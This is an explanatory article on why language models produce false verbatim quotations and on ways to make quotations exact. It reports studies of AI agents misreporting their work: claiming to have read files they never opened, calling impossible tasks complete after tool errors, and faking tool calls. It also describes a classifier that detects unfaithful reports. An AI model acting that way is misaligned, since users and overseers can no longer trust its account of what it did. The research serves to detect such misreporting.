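# Exact quotations from language models: telling retrieved text from reconstructed text

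## What it means to quote exactly, and where a model's words come from

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in answer to a request. People often ask one for somebody's exact words, such as a line from a speech, a paragraph of a court judgment, or the refund terms on a web page. The model usually puts its answer in quotation marks. The quoted words may match the source word for word (*verbatim*), or the model may have composed them to fit, and both look the same to the user. A *false verbatim* is inexact or invented wording that the user receives as an exact quotation, and the New York Times published one in April 2026.

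On 14 April the Times published *Carney seals a majority and remakes Canada's Liberal Party* (2026), about the parliamentary majority that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had just secured. Matina Stevis-Gridneff, the paper's Canada bureau chief, described how Carney had recruited five opposition members, four of them Conservatives. The article also quoted the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, as saying in a March speech that if "these turncoats have any shred of integrity left," they should resign that night and stand in a by-election the next day. The full passage is in Press Gazette's *AI in journalism* (2026), a running list of journalists' mishaps with AI.

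Poilievre never said it. In *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, Cyca (2026) recounted that a reader named Iris looked for the line in the March speeches, didn't find it, and asked about it on Bluesky on 15 April. By then or soon after, the passage was also in print, on page A7 according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. The Times corrected the article on 1 May. In a note reproduced by Willison (2026), the editors called the remark an "A.I.-generated summary of his views" that AI had "rendered as a quotation", and wrote that the reporter should have checked it. They replaced it with a real quotation from an April speech and added that Poilievre had not called the defectors turncoats in that speech.

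In the April speech, Poilievre said that constituents "should be able to petition to throw them out". He was proposing to give voters a new power. In the invented passage, he demands that the defectors resign, so the passage is a poor match for his real remark even as a summary.

A Times spokesperson told Cyca that the reporter had used AI to find Poilievre's latest public remarks, and that the tool returned links to a video of a speech along with supposedly transcribed quotations. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026) reported that the spokesperson would not name the tool and that the Times had nothing to add when the magazine asked. It is therefore unclear whether the tool had a transcript of the video or only other people's accounts of what Poilievre thinks.

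### One token at a time

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, give the example of "waxwing", which one model receives as "w", "ax" and "wing". At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token using those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text, and the model runs again on the slightly longer text. The probability that a particular quotation of n tokens comes out is the product of the steps:

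P(t₁ … tₙ | C) = P(t₁ | C) × P(t₂ | C, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | C, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Here C is the text before the quotation. The product falls quickly as the quotation gets longer. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99 and the software draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, a 25-token sentence comes out exact about 78 per cent of the time.

The calculation draws on two stores of information. The first is the *weights*, the numbers, usually billions of them, that developers adjust during training until the model predicts its training text well. They stay fixed while the model answers. Nobody can look up a document in the weights. The model may reproduce a passage word for word if it occurred very often in training, but for most documents the weights preserve only a rough impression of the subject and style.

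The *context* is the text the model can read while answering, meaning the conversation, any attached files and whatever its tools have returned. The *Glossary* from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares it to "working memory". Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* puts the limit for the company's flagship models at a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. *Retrieval* means bringing a source into the context, whether a search tool fetches it or the user pastes it in.

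A model copies, recites and composes through the same loop, which generates one token at a time. If the source is in the context, its tokens become more likely to appear in the answer. If the passage was frequent in training, the weights make its tokens more likely. Otherwise, the model favors wording that suits the speaker, the subject and the period. The loop doesn't stop when a source is missing. Quotation marks are tokens too. The model produces an opening mark because text about a speech often has one at that point, and it doesn't look anything up between that mark and the closing one.

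Feucht and colleagues studied attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Some heads copy the next token, while others carry over the meaning of a whole word and matter for tasks like translation. The researchers disabled the 32 heads that contributed most to copying tokens in Llama-2-7b, a small open model, and then had it repeat a sentence that begins "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines". The model wrote "I have reread my comments on his lines" and rearranged the rest. The separation between the two kinds of heads was less clear in one of the four models they tested, and because the heads were disabled deliberately, the experiment doesn't measure how often an intact model misquotes. It does show that a model can carry wording and meaning separately, and that it can paraphrase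 a sentence in its own context.

### Four origins of a quoted passage

A sentence long out of copyright can illustrate each of the possibilities. In 1906 Evelyn Beatrice Hall, writing as S. G. Tallentyre, published *The Friends of Voltaire*, in which she wrote, "I disapprove of what you say, but I will defend to the death ..." O'Toole (2015), in *Voltaire and a famous misquotation (French version)*, locates the sentence on pages 198 and 199. Suppose a user asks a model for Hall's exact words.

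If the user has attached the chapter, the model can copy the sentence from the context, and anyone with the file can check the answer against it. Copying is the safest way to produce a quotation, but it can still fail, as a retraction at the technology site Ars Technica showed.

With no copy in the context, the model may still produce all eighteen words correctly from its weights. This is *recitation*, and it is likely here because people have repeated the sentence for more than a century. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) documents that models can reproduce passages of some books almost word for word, at times with only the punctuation changed. But the model recites whatever wording circulated. WIST (2016), a collection of quotations, also lists a version that begins "I wholly disapprove", and a model could recite that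 version perfectly and still misquote page 198.

*Reconstruction* is composing wording that fits what the model has absorbed about a source without having the source's exact words. In an invented example, a model asked for Hall's sentence might answer, "I may detest your opinions, but I would give my life for your freedom to voice them." The book is real, and the author and idea are right, but the sentence is not in the book.

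The model may also attribute a passage to a source that does not exist, such as page 41 of *The Enemies of Voltaire*, a sequel that Hall never wrote. The words might be invented too, or they might be Hall's real sentence with a false reference. An invented source is harder to expose than a reconstruction from a real book, because the reader has no page to check, and failing to find the book could just mean that it is rare.

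Hall's sentence, quoted correctly, is the same string of characters whether the model copied it or recited it, so a reader can't tell the origin from the words. One quotation can also have more than one origin. The context includes the response itself, as Anthropic's *Context windows* explains, so every token the model writes becomes part of what it reads at the next step. A model may recite the first half of a long passage correctly, get one word wrong, and then continue from that word with text the author never wrote. A reader who checked or recognised the opening words would find them correct and have some reason to trust the rest, even though it is wrong.

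### What quotation marks assert

A writer who quotes someone and cites a source claims that the words are exact, that this person said or wrote them, and that they come from that source. The U.S. Supreme Court examined the first claim closely in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, had sued the journalist Janet Malcolm for libel over several passages in which she quoted him. In one, he says he was like an "intellectual gigolo" to two senior figures in the field. In the taped interviews, he instead says he was "much too junior within the hierarchy of analysis" for important analysts to be seen with him.

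The gist is arguably similar, and the lower court had protected altered quotations that were a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker said. The Supreme Court rejected that test for quotations that a reasonable reader would take as verbatim. The Court explained that quotation marks signal the speaker's own statement, "not a paraphrase or other indirect interpretation by an author", so readers can draw their own conclusions about the speaker.

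This is why a faithful paraphrase inside quotation marks is still false. Readers judge people by their choice of words, and a paraphrase gives them somebody else's choice. From "turncoats" and "any shred of integrity", readers can infer something about the speaker's temper, apart from the speaker's view on by-elections. On the day of the Times article, The Tyee's *Poilievre Triple Trouncing Hands Carney Majority* (2026) also described Poilievre as criticizing the defectors as turncoats, but in the writer's own words, without quotation marks. A reader can dispute that description, but it doesn't claim that the word appears in a speech.

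The same judgment also contains a case for a looser standard. The Court agreed that "any alteration of a verbatim quotation is false" in some sense, but held that an alteration counts as falsity in libel only if it materially changes the meaning. It thought it misleading to expect complete accuracy, because reporters often work from notes, speech has no punctuation, and people ramble. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, a jury later found some of Malcolm's quotations false, and one defamatory, but did not find the recklessness that libel requires.

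These reasons carry little weight for a model quoting a document. When the source is written text and it is open, a program can copy it character for character, so there is no rambling to tidy and there are no notes to decipher. The reasons apply better to a speech, since somebody has to turn sound into sentences, but once a transcript exists, a user who asks for exact words is asking for the words of the transcript. Newsrooms also set a higher standard for accuracy than legal liability does. Craig Whitney, an assistant managing editor at the Times, told the American Journalism Review that the paper's rule was "what's between quotations is what the speaker actually said", with room for changes like "going to" for "gonna". A model that reconstructs a quotation creates a statement that nobody made. *Handle Quotations with Care*, a standards memo from the American broadcaster PBS, separates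 creating such a statement, even one that "sounds generally like" the speaker, from condensing an interview, which it lets producers do.

The Court noted that an exact quotation may also distort a speaker's meaning if it is taken out of context. A verbatim match therefore shows that the wording is correct, but not that the quotation fairly represents what the speaker said.

People have also got each of the three claims wrong when quoting Hall's sentence. Someone who cites *The Friends of Voltaire* for the "wholly disapprove" version has the *wrong wording*. Someone who gives the 1906 sentence perfectly but credits Voltaire has the *wrong speaker*, and a search of Hall's book would find the words but not reveal the mistake. Bartlett's *Familiar Quotations* had the *wrong source* when it traced the saying to Voltaire's letter of 6 February 1770. Shapiro (2006), in *Voltaire's quote*, points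 out that the saying is not in that letter or in anything else Voltaire wrote.

The confusion began when Hall put quotation marks around a phrase meant to sum up Voltaire's attitude. In 1939 Hall wrote to Burdette Kinne of Columbia University about the "wholly" version, which had appeared in another of Hall's books, and apologised, saying that the phrase was "my own expression" and should not have been in inverted commas. The letter appears in *I Disapprove of What You Say* (2019). The Times's editors described nearly the same mistake in 2026, though in their case the date was also wrong.

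### The order of decisions

When asked for exact words, a model should first check whether the source's text is in its context. If it is, the model should copy from it instead of relying on memory. If not, the model should check whether a tool can open the source or the user can supply it, because fetching the page is usually more useful than estimating how well the model remembers it. Whether the text is likely to be memorized matters only when the source is out of reach. The model may well have memorized a famous sentence from 1906, but almost certainly not a politician's speech from a few weeks ago, because its training will normally have ended before anyone gave the speech.

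The Poilievre request fails at the second question. The tool had found a video, so there was something to transcribe, but the model's weights could hardly have held the speech. Without a transcript, the model could only reconstruct the wording. Whatever the answers to the other questions, the model still has to decide what to tell the user. Here a useful answer would have given the link, described Poilievre's position without quotation marks, and told the reporter that the exact words still had to be taken from the recording.

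## Finding out whether the source was opened

The tool in the Poilievre case returned a link to a video, and the link did not include any of the words spoken in the video. A model can still write fluently about a page it has never opened, because the address, the title and the user's remarks suggest what the page is about.

In *Diabolus Ex Machina*, the writer Amanda Guinzburg (2025) published unedited screenshots of an exchange that seems to have gone this way. She had asked ChatGPT to help choose several of her essays to link in a query letter to a literary agent. According to a blogger who reposted her introduction, she began to wonder whether the model was reading the essays at all. It quoted lines she hadn't written and treated broken links as if it had opened them.

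In *LLMs*, an essay from June 2025, Gary Marcus thought the model probably wasn't reading the links. He wrote that models that could open web pages might do better but would still make things up. ChatGPT had called itself "careless and dishonest", but Marcus rejected that description because the model was only predicting text that fitted the conversation. If he is right, the confession is no better as evidence than the invented lines were. When a user asks a model whether it read a page, the answer comes from the same process that produced the quotation. The text that the tools returned is much better evidence of whether the page was opened.

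### How the text fails to arrive

A dead link is usually the easiest failure to notice, because the tool returns an error. A blocked link can be harder to notice, because the site may still send back a login form, a cookie notice or the one paragraph above a paywall. Software that checks only whether the server answered will count the page as opened.

An attachment can be missing because the upload failed or because the user forgot it. The conversation then contains a reference to "the attached contract" but no contract. Many tools also return only the first part of a long file. If a court judgment runs to 90,000 characters and the tool returns the first 20,000, the model has opened the judgment and can copy from its early pages, but it doesn't have the dissent at the end.

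It is easy to rely on search results instead of the source because they contain some real wording. But a search engine picks a few lines to match the query, often with gaps between them, and the lines may come from a page that quotes the source inaccurately. If nobody has transcribed a recording of a speech, the model may have the title and description but none of the words spoken.

A model may also receive an error and carry on. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) asked a small open model to download and summarize the proceedings of a 2033 physics conference, which do not exist. The file the model saved as the proceedings contained only an error message, which included the words "Permission denied". The model then wrote that the proceedings "explore time symmetry in cosmological models" and told the user the analysis was complete.

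### Claims to have read unopened files

An *agent* is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can open files and run commands over many steps before it answers. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents claim to have read material they hadn't read. They set five review tasks of at least 100 files each, such as auditing a billing service's code or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. The agents had to deliver a one-page brief and explain how they had scoped the review.

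The researchers tested eight commercial models, running in their makers' own command-line programs, and four models whose weights anyone can download. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. The tools worked and no files were missing. The files for each task fitted inside the context window of every commercial model, so those models did not skip files for lack of room.

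To see what an agent had read, the researchers searched the output of its tools for lines that occurred in only one file. They counted a file as *touched* if at least one such line appeared, but a file name or a command didn't count. This standard is lenient because one line counts for a whole file, yet agents still left at least one file untouched in 67.9 per cent of runs.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each incomplete run's report with the list of files touched. In 52.8 per cent of the 774 incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a full review. In a further 27.5 per cent, it didn't mention that the review was incomplete. Smyth and colleagues called both kinds of report misleading, and the combined rate ranged from 59.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. When they repeated the judging eight times, the verdicts were unanimous for 91.1 per cent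 of the runs. Most of the disagreements were about whether the agent had claimed full coverage or had just not mentioned the gap.

In the most extreme example the researchers print, from the proof task, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proof files and wrote that it had read all 240 in full. It missed all three errors they had planted. The folder also held a log that discussed 96 of the proofs one by one, so an agent could write knowledgeably about many of them without opening any. Someone who asks for a quotation from a speech runs the same risk when the model has found only commentary on it.

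In one run of the same task, Claude Opus 5 instead reported that it had read 74 proofs line by line, and it called 113 unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you". Gemini 3.1 Pro touched 21 of the files but wrote that it had "cross-checked" all 240. Most readers would take that to mean the model had read them all, though the word doesn't quite mean that.

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 per cent of the planted defects, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that had touched every file.

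In a separate experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade the use of subagents, which are copies of a model that each do part of the job. Requiring them raised the average share of files touched from 86.9 to 97.3 per cent. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading also rose, from 80.7 to 93.8 per cent. But far fewer reviews were incomplete, so misleading reports fell from 46 to about 31 per cent of all runs. Covering more of the text therefore helped users overall, although it didn't make the agents more likely to disclose what they had skipped.

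These rates shouldn't be applied to a request for one sentence from one page. The researchers used large collections and scattered the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the tasks mainly against Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models. Still, nobody had broken a tool or pressed the agents to hide anything, and an admission would have taken only one sentence.

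Developers have begun to test simpler cases, in which the input is missing. *Honesty & Hallucinations* is a guide to the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model. According to the guide, Anthropic used two sets of 500 prompts. Prompts in one set request work that needs tools the model doesn't have, such as reading a file or querying a database. The other set includes prompts that refer to absent attachments. A model fails if it claims to have the tool or invents the missing content. The guide also reports that the model scored 95.4 per cent on MASK, which measures whether pressure can make a model assert something it believes to be false. A user who forgets an attachment applies no pressure, so a high MASK score is little evidence of how a model will respond in that case.

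For its *GPT-5.4 Thinking* card, OpenAI repeated the tests for deception it had first discussed with GPT-5 and added one called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". As the name suggests, a tool call does not prove that the model consulted a source.

### Detecting a false report from inside the model

Xu and colleagues studied agents that could not obtain the source at all. They adapted five kinds of impossible task from an earlier benchmark and ran them on three small open models, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B-it. They called an episode *unfaithful* if the final report presented the task as done.

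| What the researchers arranged | Unfaithful reports |
|---|---|
| The tools for reading documents return errors | 162 of 357 |
| The file opens, but its content doesn't answer the question | 243 of 354 |
| The required file is irrelevant, and a similarly named file nearby looks useful | 122 of 359 |
| Search may find the document's web page or snippets, but the download fails | 252 of 352 |
| The document doesn't exist | 161 of 357 |

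The failed download produced the highest share. This fits the worry about search snippets, since the model had something plausible to write from. The shares are rough because the researchers ran extra episodes to balance the two labels. They also added 1,431 solvable tasks that the agents completed, so that a detector could not do well by labeling every claim of success false.

The definition compares two yes-or-no judgments. Let φ_exec be 1 if the record of the run supports the claim that the agent did the task as requested, and let φ_report be 1 if the final report claims or strongly implies that it did. The report is unfaithful when

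φ_exec < φ_report

which can only mean 0 for the work and 1 for the report. An agent that falls back on web search or general knowledge is still faithful if it tells the user so.

Human annotators supplied the labels, and Xu and colleagues cross-checked them with GPT-4o-mini, which agreed on 564 of 584 episodes. They gave GPT-4o-mini detailed instructions on what counts as telling the user. The model being tested had to explain in its answer that the source was unavailable, irrelevant or otherwise unusable. Vague wording such as "based on available information" did not count if the answer otherwise looked normal. This is a good rule for quotations too, because every answer is based on available information, and a reader can't learn from that phrase whether the model had the speech open.

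The detector in MCAIR doesn't read the report. At each step of a run, every layer of a model turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, its *internal representations*. The researchers took the list for the last token of the input at each step and joined three pieces:

z = [h₁ ; weighted mean of h_(T−k) … h_(T−1) ; h_T]

Here h₁ comes from the first step, when the model has just received the task, and h_T from the step that produces the report. The middle piece averages the two or three steps before the report and gives the later ones more weight. A simple classifier, logistic regression, then converts z into a risk between 0 and 1:

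risk = σ(w·z + b)

The researchers fitted the weights w and the constant b to the labelled episodes. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The same formula works partway through a run if the current step is used in place of the final one.

On unseen tasks, the classifier ranked a random unfaithful episode above a random faithful one 91 to 93 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The best language-model judge did so about 83 or 84 per cent of the time. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier caught 83 to 88 per cent of the unfaithful episodes, and roughly a quarter of the episodes it flagged were faithful.

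When the risk exceeds 0.5 during a run, MCAIR replaces the agent's next instruction with one to audit itself. The agent must check whether it obtained the required evidence, which tools failed, and whether it switched to another source. A similar check can make the agent revise the final report up to twice. The table shows the percentage of unfaithful reports on the impossible tasks. The "pressure" prompt told the agent not to give up, and the "honesty" prompt told it to report what it could not obtain.

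| Model and prompt | Without MCAIR | With MCAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, pressure | 80.9 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, honesty | 33.1 | 9.8 |
| Gemma3-12B-it, pressure | 57.9 | 18.4 |
| Gemma3-12B-it, honesty | 37.7 | 14.0 |

The reduction averaged 40.6 percentage points across all conditions. The honesty prompt, which is only a few lines long, produced much of the reduction by itself. MCAIR took less than 0.2 milliseconds to compute the risk once the internal representations were available, and the average run got shorter because agents gave up sooner on tasks they couldn't do.

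The main obstacle is that people who use a commercial model through a website or API normally can't see its internal representations. The classifier also depends on the tasks it was trained on. For Qwen3-8B, a classifier trained without any web-retrieval tasks ranked web-retrieval episodes no better than chance, and it needed labelled examples of such tasks to improve. In one episode that the classifier missed, the model had to find the last ingredient of an "Alchemist's Stone" in a presentation that contained only filler. The model answered "Philosopher's Stone", and the classifier put the risk at 0.00037.

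Xu and colleagues didn't compare MCAIR with a plain record of what the tools returned. Such a record should be enough for three of their five kinds of task, because in those the source text never arrived. The classifier is more useful when a file opened normally but contained the wrong thing.

### Logging what arrived

The software that runs the tools should keep the log, because a model's own account of its tool calls also needs checking. Smyth and colleagues cite an extreme example from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The evaluator METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

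For each fetch, the log should record the address or file name, the final address after any redirects, the time, any error, and the returned text itself. The log should also include attachments and pasted text, or the system will wrongly report that it doesn't have a document the user has just supplied. The software should record how much of the text arrived, as a number of characters or pages out of the total. If it can't determine the total, it should log the total length as unknown and not assume that the text is complete.

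Somebody or something also has to look at the text. In the case of the 2033 proceedings, a file did exist and it wasn't empty, so a log of names and sizes would have shown a success. Simple checks for the expected title, author and date would catch many error pages and login forms. The log can then limit what the answer may claim:

| What the log contains | What the answer may claim |
|---|---|
| An error, a login form or no text | That the source could not be opened |
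| Search snippets only | That these words appeared in search results |
| The first 20,000 of 90,000 characters | That the model read this part, with no claim about the rest |
| The full text of the right document | That the model had the whole document available |

How to phrase these admissions is a separate problem, taken up under "What to say when the exact words are not available".

A log needs some storage and a modest amount of programming. It may also hold private or copyrighted documents, so the operator has to decide how long to keep them. Comparing the log with free prose takes more computation, because a second model has to interpret phrases like "cross-checked". When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the full record of each run to judge, it used about 5,000 tokens and two seconds per run on average. The software can generate the statement of coverage directly from the log with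 less computation, so that the model never has to describe its own reading. A test suite can use the same log to score the model's claims.

Quotations need stricter rules than Smyth and colleagues needed for file reviews, in two respects. They credited the main agent with anything a subagent had read, but if the subagent returns only a summary, the main agent doesn't have the original wording to copy. Smyth and colleagues also counted text as read even if it later dropped out of the context window, as early material may do in a long session. Before the model quotes a passage, the software should confirm that the passage is in the context of the model writing the answer, and fetch it again if it isn't.

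Even when a log shows that a file was opened, the model may report something other than what the file contains. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a proof with a planted error and asked it to sign off on the proof. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct, familiar form and didn't mention the change. The researchers' interpretation is that the model may have reconstructed a familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file.

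## Copying words from a source the model has

Once the right text is in the context, most chat systems have the model write out the quotation one token at a time. Nothing in that process forces the quotation to match the source, so the model can change a word, stop a sentence early or run two sentences together.

### The Ars Technica retraction

On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python plotting library matplotlib. Shambaugh had rejected a code change from an account he identified as an AI agent, and a post attacking him then appeared on the agent's website. The story quoted Shambaugh's blog as warning that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace", but 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reported that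 the sentence isn't in the blog. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh cited another false quotation from the story and said Ars had never contacted him.

Ars Technica withdrew the story, and on 15 February its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, published a retraction. The *Editor’s Note* (2026) confirms that an AI tool generated the quotations and calls this "a serious failure of our standards". It doesn't name the tool or explain how the quotations got into the article.

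Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter and one of the story's two authors, explained what happened in a statement that Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reproduces at length. He wrote that he was in bed with COVID and a fever, adding material from Shambaugh's new post to an existing draft. He tried an experimental tool, built on Anthropic's Claude Code, to "extract relevant verbatim source material" for his outline. The tool refused, he wrote, because the post described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. During that conversation he "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version" of Shambaugh's words. He didn't check the quotations in his notes against the blog before putting them in the draft. Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* reported that he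 had lost his job by the end of the month.

Fisher, Shambaugh and 404 Media together establish that the quotations were false and that an AI tool produced them. The refusal, the pasting and the paraphrase are known only from Edwards's account. Before Edwards posted it, Shambaugh guessed that a chatbot had failed to open his blog, because it blocks AI scrapers, and had made up plausible quotations instead. That would make the case similar to the Poilievre quotation, where the model may never have had the speaker's words. If Edwards's account is right, though, ChatGPT had the whole post in its context.

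Edwards's account doesn't clearly show a model failing to copy. He asked the tool that refused for verbatim text, but he doesn't say that he repeated the request to ChatGPT, which could reasonably have paraphrased the post when explaining why the other tool had rejected it. If it did, the mistake came when he moved the wording into his notes without marking it as a paraphrase. According to Aftermath, the post was only a couple of pages long, so searching it for each quotation would have taken very little time.

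### Where retyping goes wrong

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, gave models contracts, scientific articles and computer code, and asked for exact passages from them. To see where the copying broke down, the researchers compared the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens:

source margin = score of the correct source token − score of the strongest alternative

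If the margin is positive and the software always picks the top-scoring token, the model copies correctly at that step. Most margins were large, and the errors clustered where the margin was close to zero. In one example, a model copying a random key wrote a lowercase "p" instead of a capital. In another, the researchers asked for the full description of a laboratory procedure, and the model stopped after the first sentence. The margin had fallen below zero at "Control", the first word of the next sentence, which explained how the scientists had treated the control cells. Every word the model wrote was correct, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect a missing sentence.

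Models also run past the end of the requested passage, or lose their place within it. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest why models lose their place. A model could copy by position, finding the 40th token of the source when it needs the 40th token of the copy. Or it could copy by local context, finding the last few tokens it wrote and continuing with whatever followed them in the source. The second method fails when the same phrase occurs twice. The researchers conjecture that models combine the two methods. In support, they found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro copied less accurately as the input became more repetitive.

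Those inputs were artificial strings of two symbols, so the failure rates don't carry over to ordinary prose. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports that models copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly but made mistakes copying randomized lorem ipsum, a mock Latin filler text. Models will often copy an ordinary sentence correctly, but the explanation from Wen and colleagues is more worrying for contracts and judgments, which repeat many phrases.

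*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) includes a small example that seems to show the problem in normal English. A document about schools contains the phrase "Inclusive and culturally responsive learning environments". A few lines later, a sentence starts with "Inclusive and culturally responsible learning environments". When the model copied this sentence, it changed "responsible" to "responsive", which is arguably the better word, but kept everything else, including the missing apostrophe in "students value". It may have followed the earlier occurrence of "Inclusive and culturally", or it may have replaced an odd word with the usual one.

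### One paragraph, several designs

Suppose a shop's returns policy contains this invented paragraph of 60 words:

> Customers may return any unopened item within thirty days of delivery. The shop will refund the full purchase price to the original payment card. This refund does not apply to items bought in a clearance sale. For those items, the shop will issue store credit for the full purchase price, less the cost of return postage, within ten working days.

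A customer asks for the exact sentence about refunds. The key sentence begins "The shop will refund", but the next sentence, about clearance, limits that promise.

The simplest design is to instruct the model to copy the sentence exactly. This works with any model and needs no extra software, but the user pays for the quotation's output tokens, and the copy isn't guaranteed to be exact. The model will probably return the right sentence, but "the full purchase price" occurs twice in the paragraph, so a model copying by local context could continue from the wrong place and write "The shop will refund the full purchase price, less the cost of return postage." This merges two real sentences into a rule that the shop doesn't have.

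### Pointing to the passage

Alternatively, the model can give the location of the passage and let software copy it. The software splits the document into sentences, numbers them and puts them in the context. The model answers with a number, such as "2", and the software looks up that sentence in its stored copy and inserts it between quotation marks. According to Willison, Matt Yeung described this pattern as "Deterministic Quoting" because the model has no chance to alter the words.

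When the model gives a sentence number and software inserts the sentence, the quotation is guaranteed to match the stored copy. If the software made that copy from a bad scan, the quotation will include the scanning errors. The sentence numbers add some input tokens, but the model writes only a number instead of the whole passage. A developer also has to write or choose a program to split the text into sentences, and a crude one will break a sentence after "Dr." or "No."

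Character ranges let the model quote part of a sentence, but they are more error-prone. The key sentence occupies characters 71 to 144, counting from zero. If the model gives 75 as the start, the quotation begins "shop will refund". Models process text as tokens, so they can easily be off by a few characters. Sentence numbers are safer when a whole sentence will do.

A model can still point to the wrong sentence. If it answers "4", the customer gets an exact copy of the rule about store credit. Even the correct answer, "2", leaves out the clearance exception, so a customer who bought a clearance item would expect money back. The model could return sentences 2 and 3 together, or the software could always display the neighbouring sentences. Both options make the answer longer, but I don't think the refund rule should be quoted without its exception.

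LongCite, a 2025 system by Jiajie Zhang, Yushi Bai and colleagues, cited specific passages when answering questions about long documents, where a reference to the whole file is little help to a reader. Model providers have since built ways of pointing to source passages into their APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' software uses a model. In Anthropic's version, the developer attaches the documents and turns citations on. The model writes its citations in a standard format, and according to Anthropic, software then parses them into the cited text and its location. For a plain-text document, the location is a range of characters.

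Anthropic states in *Citations* that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The citations feature uses slightly more input tokens, but the quoted text doesn't count towards output tokens. Anthropic also reports that the feature had higher recall and precision than prompting in its own tests. As Willison notes, the developer still has to find and supply the relevant documents.

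A valid pointer can still lead to an unhelpful passage, such as the refund sentence without its exception. The guarantee also covers only the cited text that the software extracts. The model writes the rest of the answer as usual and may retype any words it puts in quotation marks there. An application that needs exact words should display the extracted text as the quotation.

### Restricting the next token

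Software can also let the model write the quotation but block every token that would depart from the source. If q is the quotation so far, the permitted next tokens are

allowed(q) = {x₍ⱼ₊₁₎ : q occurs in the source and ends at position j}

together with the closing quotation mark. Here x₍ⱼ₊₁₎ is the source token that follows that occurrence of q. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and picks from what remains. After "The shop will refund the full purchase price", the source continues only with "to", so the merged sentence about postage becomes impossible.

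With this design, the first few tokens can determine which passage the model quotes. Suppose the model starts with a lowercase "the shop will" because it is fitting the quotation into its own sentence. In the policy, those exact characters occur only in the sentence about store credit, so the software permits only "issue" as the next word. The customer asked about refunds but gets a verbatim quotation that answers a different question: "the shop will issue store credit for the full purchase price". The model may also close the quotation too early. The design also requires control over how the software picks tokens, which customers of a commercial API often don't have.

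*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained to write a claim, a document title and a supporting quotation, separated by special punctuation. Software restricted the quotation to text from the retrieved documents. Human raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. The answers passed both tests for 80 per cent of a set of factual questions and 67 per cent of a set that asked for explanations. When the system declined the third of questions whose answers had the lowest predicted quality, the figures rose to 90 and 80 per cent.

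The failures that remained were not failures of wording. GopherCite wrote its answer first and the quotation afterwards:

P(answer, evidence | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(evidence | answer, question, documents)

The model wrote its answer first and then chose evidence to go with it. Menick and colleagues warned that their models could select misleading evidence even from authoritative sources. When a user asks for a quotation, it seems better to select the passage first and write any commentary afterwards.

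Strict rules can also conflict with the format of the answer. When Zhang and colleagues tested a restricted decoder on contracts, it reproduced none of the clauses exactly. The clauses had to go inside JSON, a data format that writes line breaks and quotation marks with an added backslash, so the correct output would not always match the source character for character. A rule that copied the longest matching continuation also scored zero on contracts, because it could not reliably detect where the requested clause ended.

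Their own method, CopyGen, is less strict. When the model's recent output matches the source, a small trained component proposes a stretch of source text to copy. The software runs the proposed tokens through the model, adds a learned correction to each source margin, and keeps the tokens up to the first one whose corrected margin isn't positive. In the laboratory example, the correction raised the margin at "Control" and the model then copied the missing sentence. Because CopyGen can accept many tokens at once, it was on average about 15 times as fast as ordinary decoding. It also raised exact-match scores, but it doesn't guarantee a verbatim quotation. It needs training examples and access to the model's internals. With Qwen3-8B, a version trained only on articles and code brought no improvement on contracts.

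### Repairing a retyped quotation

Software can instead let the model retype the passage and then replace the draft with the most similar text in the source. Yeginbergen and colleagues measured similarity by comparing the sets of words in the draft, A, and in a source passage, B:

J(A, B) = number of words in both ÷ number of words in either

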